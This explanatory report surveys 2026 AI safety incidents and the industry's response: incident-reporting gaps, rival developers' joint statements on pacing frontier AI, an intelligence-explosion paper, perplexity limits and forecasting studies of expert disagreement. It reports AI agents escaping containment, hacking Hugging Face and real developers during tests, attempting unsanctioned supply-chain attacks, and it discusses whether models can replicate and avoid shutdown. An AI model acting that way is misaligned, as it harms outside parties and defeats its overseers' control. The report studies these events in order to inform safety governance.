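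Anthropic introduced more thorough monitoring and set requirements for contractors that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The UK AISI paused its highest-risk tests while it tightened internet controls and set up live monitoring, and it had resumed most of its work by 1 October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

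Some of these lessons passed between organisations. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure and found intrusions that two of the victims had not noticed. It later built a test inspired by part of OpenAI's incident. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested the model for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which the institute had seen mainly in an Anthropic model. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted these attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

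But another organisation's disclosure did not always lead to changes in time. The attacks in AISI's test took place between 25 and 28 July, several days after OpenAI's announcement, while AISI's models still had open internet access. OpenAI had announced an escape from a sealed environment, so the relevance to a test with deliberate internet access may not have been obvious. OpenAI's pause in training, probably the most expensive change, followed an incident of its own. Anthropic initially drew lessons from OpenAI's containment failure but argued that its own models had a different problem. It changed that view only in response to its own transcripts.

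The companies came to agree that the hazard exists, but agreed less about its size. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot", and Anthropic called its own cases serious. Anthropic considered the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. OpenAI found that its commercial instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer infrastructure in the same kind of test, but still warned that current abilities made loss of control possible. The calls for slower development followed in September.

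Meta's position is harder to judge. AISI's list of recent incidents includes a report that one of Meta's models hacked another company during testing. AISI cited a news report for this case and the organisations' own accounts for the others.

### What an accident board would add

Aviation has permanent bodies that investigate accidents, and the nuclear industry has shared systems for learning from them. AI has no equivalent with access to every developer's records. The Record reported in August that the 2026 disclosures had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards across the industry.

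Without common reporting rules, developers largely choose what to disclose and when, though they have some legal duties. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. But it counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or bodily injury, which none of these three cases did. Another category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether an incident like OpenAI's qualifies. A common rule would need to cover serious failures even when they hurt nobody.

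An accident board could also demand records that investigators now receive by agreement. METR has worked on or prepared reviews of all three cases, which makes them easier to compare, but each organisation gave it access voluntarily. A board with legal powers could examine a company that refused access. It could also ask for the training information that AISI lacked, although developers would worry about revealing commercial secrets.

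Public databases already collect AI incidents. The AISI case appears on the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page, which groups several reports under one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also runs an incident monitor. Its entry on a separate case, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), has an AI-written summary and a warning that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. Such databases help people find public cases, but they cannot include an internal alert like OpenAI's in June unless someone discloses it. Other companies could have learned from that alert before the attack on Hugging Face.

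People who report problems need protection too. SB 53 protects some employees who raise serious dangers, but an engineer in another country may have none. Companies also want protection, because a frank account of a failure could help someone sue them. The Frontier Model Forum has called for clearer legal protections for sharing information. However, shielding companies completely would be unfair to victims. One compromise would keep a board's report out of court but let victims use the underlying facts.

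Singapore's pilot is the most concrete current proposal for international reporting. Anthropic is also setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. Unlike an accident board, neither could compel a company to cooperate.

Anthropic attributed the limits of its July analysis to its desire to disclose the incidents quickly, and had to correct its conclusion six weeks later. A strict deadline could produce more such errors. But if Anthropic had waited until September, other developers would have had no reason to check their own tests in the meantime. A board could therefore require a brief early notice and a fuller report later. The board would also have to withhold some details, since transcripts can expose victims and help attackers.

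Reporting rules could discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic had three intrusions to report in July because it searched 141,006 runs, and a competitor that searched none would have had nothing to disclose. A duty to report incidents would therefore work better if companies also had to search for them.

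## Joint statements and papers by rival developers in 2026

While investigators were still studying the July 2026 incidents, employees of competing developers began to sign statements about what might happen next. The signatories endorsed a text, whereas reviewers of the International AI Safety Report had only commented on a draft. Most of the statements concern automated AI research and the loss of control it could cause.

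### One sentence in 2023

The precedent was a one-sentence statement from May 2023, reproduced on the campaign page *AI Safety Briefing*, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signatories, according to the news report *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*.

People could sign the sentence whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 25%. They might also have had different hazards in mind, such as terrorists with engineered viruses or machines that escape control. Nobody had to name a test that could prove them wrong or give anything up. The sentence made it common knowledge that leading executives were willing to call the hazard real, but it did not establish agreement at the other three levels.

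### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a longer statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools to intentionally slow progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support.

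The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list of names on the first day.

| Employer | Signatures | Share of all signatures | A senior signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist |
| Google | 191 | 17% | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |
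| Others | 18 | 2% | John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines |

Two days later the total was 1,273 and the employers included xAI and Mistral AI, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). Willison put the total at 1,324 in early August.

The list does not include staff totals, but the companies' rough sizes show that most employees had not signed. Google and Meta each employ tens of thousands of people, so well under 1% of their staff signed on the first day, though most of their staff do not work on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are much smaller, but each has thousands of employees, so signatories were probably a minority there too. Signing was presumably easier at Anthropic than at Meta because Anthropic's chief executive had signed and Meta's had not. Each of the 62 signatures from Meta may therefore be stronger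 evidence of private concern than each of the 533 from Anthropic. Almost a quarter of all signatories stayed anonymous.

Neither Altman nor Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis was among the named signatories, although both had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so his absence did not mean that he objected. The named signatories also did not include Musk, Zuckerberg or anyone from a Chinese developer. An international effort could not cover all frontier AI development without China.

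### What the signatories thought they had signed

Seventy signatories added comments, and they interpreted the request very differently. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not yet consider the pace dangerous and wanted only the option to slow down. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean shifting more of the work to safety, not reducing the pace of research.

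They also disagreed about governments. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, while Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI described his endorsement as conflicted because he feared how any government might use such powerful technology. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Lauren Deason of Meta supported the effort but thought someone still had to clarify what the "ability to deliberately pace" development meant.

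Only 6% of the signatories commented, and people with strong views are more likely to comment, so the whole group may have been less divided. Views also differed within one company. Zhao wrote that AI would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks", but less than two months later his chief executive, Zuckerberg, was relying on competition to make models safe.

Schulman gave the best reason for signing such an open-ended text. He wanted to establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google thought that coordination would become possible once people at every company, in China and the United States, saw that the others wanted to slow down too.

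Whether they are right depends on what a company gains by racing alone. Suppose each of two companies gets 3 units if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that slows down alone gets nothing. If racing alone is worth 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw in the industry. An enforced rule could solve it, but common knowledge cannot. If racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the faster company would be the first to have a serious accident, each company should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. A public statement could then be enough to get both to slow down. The signatories' request for governance tools suits the first case, while Schulman and Klingner's hopes depend on the second.

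### The argument for an intelligence explosion

"Pacing the Frontier" contains little argument for why automated research would be dangerous. On 28 September, twenty-two researchers published such an argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a University of Cambridge programme on AI policy. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The researchers include Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as Song, who gave her university post as her affiliation. None listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. Bengio is also a co-author, so the paper is not independent support for the assessments he chairs.

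The proposed mechanism is a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a person a working day. That is enough for the daily work of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

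Chan and colleagues draw their evidence that the loop has begun largely from Anthropic. Between January 2025 and May 2026, AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits to over 80%. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI finished with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Chan and colleagues also extrapolate from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continues, AI systems will be able to do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They call the extrapolation tentative and point out that GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

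Even full automation would not guarantee an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The most important crux, a question whose answer would change one side's mind, is therefore the size of the "returns to research effort", written *r*. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, the growth rate of software quality, *A*, is proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β, where λ measures how much additional researchers contribute and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. *r* is the ratio λ/β, and progress speeds up as the software improves if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

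Averages from past AI research are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent gains in training efficiency. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

That result is sensitive to *r*. The central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges for two of them extend below 0.75. With *r* at 0.8 and the same β, nine doublings would take more than six years, with each taking longer than the last. Believers and sceptics can therefore accept the same model and data and still expect opposite outcomes.

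More analysis of the same data may not settle the matter. The data come from years when companies were also adding computing power very quickly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and this would make them too low. Computing power could also limit progress. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether experiments do have to grow this way. Training runs that last three months or more could slow the loop too. The paper also acknowledges that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion.

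Companies hold most of the missing data, so Chan and colleagues first recommend that governments obtain it. Governments could require standard reports on how much research AI systems do, how fast algorithms improve, and how spending divides between people, experiments and AI labour. Those figures would help narrow the range for *r*. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare ways to constrain automated research, such as limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and to write emergency plans for a loss of control. They warn that a badly designed system could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. They present most of these measures as options to "consider", which made it easier for employees of four competing companies to put their names to them.

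### What Google DeepMind measured

Google DeepMind published a result in October 2026 that seems to contradict the paper. According to a Decrypt report that month, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed one new model's unusually strong score to more computing power and organisational investment.

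In an interview published on 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker claim than saying AI can do the work alone. AI's help may also have kept the index rising steadily when progress would otherwise have slowed, in which case both statements are true. Or the lab may have sped up between October and November. Measuring the index for a few more months could help distinguish between these explanations.

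The amount of code a company produces is a poor guide to the pace of its research. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, yet METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing only about twice as fast as before. If coding takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it eight times faster while the rest takes as long as before, the project needs 65% of the original time, so the team works only about one and a half times as fast. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could therefore report similar amounts of AI-written code while disagreeing about whether progress has accelerated. The standard reports that Chan and colleagues proposed would help if they measured results as well as AI's share of the work.

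### The September calls for a slowdown

Two weeks before the Cambridge paper appeared, the heads of the companies had gone further than their employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Martin’s *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

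Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or other dangerous behaviour, but that another year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed a law with "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own development.

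The companies agreed less about how to slow down. Altman copied Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei thought some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and required government support. Of the possible international agreements, he thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, would be the easiest, followed by shared tests before release and then a speed limit on self-improvement.

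Amodei gave the Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for calling for restraint when he did, and it had shaken Altman too. But the incident cannot have started the concern among rivals. On 4 June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, as Axios noted.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew attention to the subject in the week before the essay. Martin wrote that Coxon had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had echoed the warning. The resignation may help to explain the timing in September, but more than 1,100 employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier. Martin also pointed to misuse, citing an Anthropic report on users who had tried to get Claude's help with research relevant to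 biological weapons.

Amodei's other reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR's November estimate for Anthropic supports this claim, but Google DeepMind's October result does not, at least for Google DeepMind. So the leaders could agree on a slowdown in September without agreeing on how much progress had accelerated.

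Commercial interest could also have played a part. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would suit the leader, while a company that was behind would benefit if the leader slowed down. But investors also reward growth, and Martin noted that AI shares fell after the calls. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. Delaying such a large sale is costly, so it is better evidence of sincere concern than an essay, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait.

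### How to measure what should be limited

Companies that want to limit progress must agree on how to measure it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on a shared measure called perplexity. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

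Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and testers record the probability it gave to the one that did. If the geometric mean of these recorded probabilities is 1 in 8, the perplexity is 8. Better models have lower scores. The measure's practical advantages are that testers can use any text the model has not seen, they need no answer key, and no model reaches a perfect score.

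On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The most serious objection for safety is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. OpenAI had found that this kind of training reinforced its agents' probing of their environment before the attack on Hugging Face. The limit is intended to prevent loss of control, but it could encourage companies to use more of a kind of training that might contribute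 to it.

Even an honest comparison of perplexity takes some care, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 12. The second model predicted the passage better despite its higher perplexity. Its uncertainty is about 3.6 bits per token, or about 717 bits for the passage, while the first model's is 3 bits per token, or 750 bits. Companies could solve this problem by reporting bits per character on the same secret text, but that would not answer Kaplan's objections.

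Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed "Pacing the Frontier". Four months later they disagreed about what evidence should trigger a limit, which the petition had left open. This dispute is more productive than one over whether the hazard exists, since researchers can test how well perplexity tracks the abilities that worry them. If it tracks them badly, the companies could combine several measures, but they would then have to agree on how to weight them.

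### A joint plan for broken cryptography

The day after Kaplan's reply, the two companies showed that they could also agree on a plan. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, which on 2 December called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

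The table rates the year's statements, and the sentence of 2023, on the four levels of agreement.

| Statement | Hazard exists | Its size | Evidence that would settle it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction sentence, 2023 | Yes | No | No | Only that it deserves priority |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Yes | No | No | Develop tools, but no agreement on when to use them |
| Cambridge paper | Yes, as a possibility | A wide range | Largely, through data that companies hold | Options for governments |
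| September calls | Yes | No | No | Slow down; Anthropic and OpenAI accept embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply | Yes | No | Disputed | Explore limits, with no agreed measure |
| Cryptography statement | Yes | Serious, but no immediate public threat | Yes | Replace the methods by set dates |

The cryptography statement is the only one with dates, partly because of the kind of evidence behind it. A specialist who knows the method can check whether a mathematical weakness exists. Sceptics can't dismiss it as the product of an artificial test, as they can with a simulated blackmail attempt. Two research teams also found weaknesses separately, although the companies did not reveal whether these were the same ones.

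A remedy was also available, because the US standards agency, NIST, had already published post-quantum standards. Both companies were planning to adopt them and only had to do so sooner. No comparable standard exists for preventing misalignment, so even if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on the exact probability of losing control of a model, they would still have to invent much of the solution.

The incentives also differed. A company that replaces its encryption protects its own and its customers' data whatever its rivals do, without giving up any lead in AI. Slowing research helps everyone but sets back the company that does it. If the remedy had required either company to fall behind, the evidence alone might not have produced a plan.

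The companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries to avoid helping attackers, so independent cryptographers cannot yet judge how severe the weaknesses are. The plan covers only the damaged cryptography. Both companies promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they set no date or limit for developing models that can find such attacks. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

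## Forecasting studies that measured whether experts changed their minds

The reports, tests and statements described so far came with no record of what people believed beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has collected such records since 2022. In two of its studies, people who disagreed about the danger of AI gave estimates before and after arguing for weeks or months, and the estimates hardly changed.

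### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to a summary by the institute and Bridget Williams. Eighty were experts, and 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that teams competed for cash prizes. Participants also had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments.

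*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change the forecasts of either AI experts or superforecasters. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

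Critics blamed the study's design for the lack of convergence. Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, better-informed people with more time should have converged.

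### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested this with 22 participants in April and May 2023, using an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

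The sceptics first read Holden Karnofsky's essays *The Most Important Century* and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also questioned experts from Open Philanthropy, DeepMind and a British research agency in three one-hour sessions. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views before looking for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

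The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how politicians and the public had reacted to AI since the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of the shift in public opinion that had led to the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023. A joint statement that a hazard is real can therefore reassure a worried reader by making a coordinated response seem more likely.

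Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about itself. The definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. The two sides' median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years were 1% and 32%.

### How to calculate the value of a crux

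Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. They needed a way to rank them. An event that would shock a sceptic is a poor crux if the sceptic is almost sure it won't happen, and so is a likely event that would change nobody's estimate. The researchers' measure, the value of information, combines the two considerations. They give the example of a forecaster who is wondering whether AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown:

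1. She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%.
2. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show these abilities, in which case she would raise her estimate to 28%.
3. Her two possible future estimates have to average 20%, so if AI does not show the abilities, her estimate must fall to (20 − 0.35 × 28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.
4. A move from *p* to *q* is worth *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) bits of information. That gives 0.0265 bits for the rise and 0.0088 for the fall.
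5. Weighted by their chances, these come to 0.35 × 0.0265 + 0.65 × 0.0088, or about 0.015 bits.

She would gain 0.72 bits of information on average if she learned for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The crux provides about 2% of that, which was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, estimates how much closer an answer would bring two people's forecasts. A sceptic with the alias Blake is at 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael is at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. Their crux is whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If the answer is yes, Yael rises to 30.5% and Blake barely moves, so the gap grows to about 30 points. If the answer is no, Yael drops to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19. Blake and Yael's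 combined estimate of the chance of a yes is 22%, so the expected gap afterwards is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5.35%, or about 1.2 points.

### What would change their minds

That was the best crux they found. It was the strongest for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting two versions of the question together. The table compares it with some others, and the last column shows the expected effect on the median pair.

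| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 1% | 25% | Falls 5.35% |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 2% | 15% | Falls 1.43% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | Grows 1.64% |
| The US carries out at least 4 of 12 proposed AI policies | 15% | 65% | Grows 7.10% |
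| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | Grows 10.33% |

The METR question would narrow the disagreement mostly if the answer is no, because the concerned group would then lower its estimates a little. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic thought a yes very unlikely. Logic also limits how much any sceptic can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

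Of the questions about the years to 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics these people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group they were alignment researchers. The median sceptic would not change their view if alignment researchers became less worried. Participants were probably treating their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence rather than following the crowd, but they did not treat the other side's opinions the same way. Some popular topics, including faster US economic growth and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release, were uninformative for the median member of either group.

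These rankings are rough because each group had only 11 people, so chance could have produced much of the order, especially among the sceptics' lower-ranked questions. Some answers also changed with more thought. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on a question about two escalating AI disasters, their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%.

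### The next few years and the next thousand

The two groups disagreed about some events before 2030, as the table shows, but settling any one of those questions would close little of the gap because most of the disagreement was about what would happen later. In the 2022 tournament, too, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term progress in AI while disagreeing about extinction.

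Sceptics and the concerned group gave similar odds that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median estimates of 90% and 88%. But the sceptics expected the remaining tasks, robotics and wide adoption to take much longer, and saw no strong reason to think AI would develop goals that required killing everyone. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

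The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the population or making people's lives miserable.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No such outcome by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this result because it means even some sceptics see a real chance of disaster. But the result is weak evidence of agreement, because nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries, and two people can reach similar totals by imagining quite different events. The timing also matters more than the total to a developer deciding whether to release a model next month.

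Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the dispute to general beliefs about the world. Sceptics started from the observation that change is usually slow and that long chains of predicted events usually fail at some step. The concerned group started from what happened to other species after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments. More data about AI will not easily settle which starting point is better.

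### What has happened since

One of the cruxes has already occurred. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). In 2023 the sceptics had thought such a result more likely than the concerned group had. The median sceptic expected that it would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and the median concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried if it happened. If participants reacted as they predicted, the result should have narrowed the gap only slightly, by reassuring the concerned group. The growth shown in the table is an average that also includes the more likely case, in which AI solved none of the problems.

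Another crux was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive systems after the system had sought power, for instance by hacking on its own initiative. Sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. The incidents of July 2026 came close to meeting this condition. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some training afterwards, but it is arguable whether a pause counts as disabling a system. The incident does not satisfy the METR crux, because people did stop the agents, and that crux remains open until the end of 2030.

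A third crux was whether AI would forecast more accurately than a team of superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on one leaderboard. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the impression that superforecasters were "bullish" about AI overtaking them, though the company has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead.

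The institute does not appear to have published new estimates from the 22 participants, so it is not known whether these events changed their minds. People may not be able to predict their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because governments were paying more attention.

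By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

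Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on green technology, which weakens the apparent support that the AI results give the worried side. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their beliefs about long-term risk. A sceptic can therefore admit to having misjudged the speed of AI progress and still find little in these results to discredit a low estimate of extinction risk.

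### A panel that asks again

The institute's newest project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), runs monthly surveys over three years of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and the general public. In early results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how large those effects would be and how quickly they would come, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

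Early criticism of the panel shows that a survey can easily mismeasure agreement. A reader objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* that panellists had to choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no option to reject all three. The institute also corrected its report after another critic found an error involving a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgement. Readers who took those answers as ordinary probabilities would have misunderstood what the experts believed.

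In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel repeated a question from the previous summer for the first time. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The next survey asked about the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Repeated questions can show that opinions have changed, but not why. To test whether a shared assessment changes them, the institute would need to show it to a random half of the panel.

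### Whether a company is easier to move

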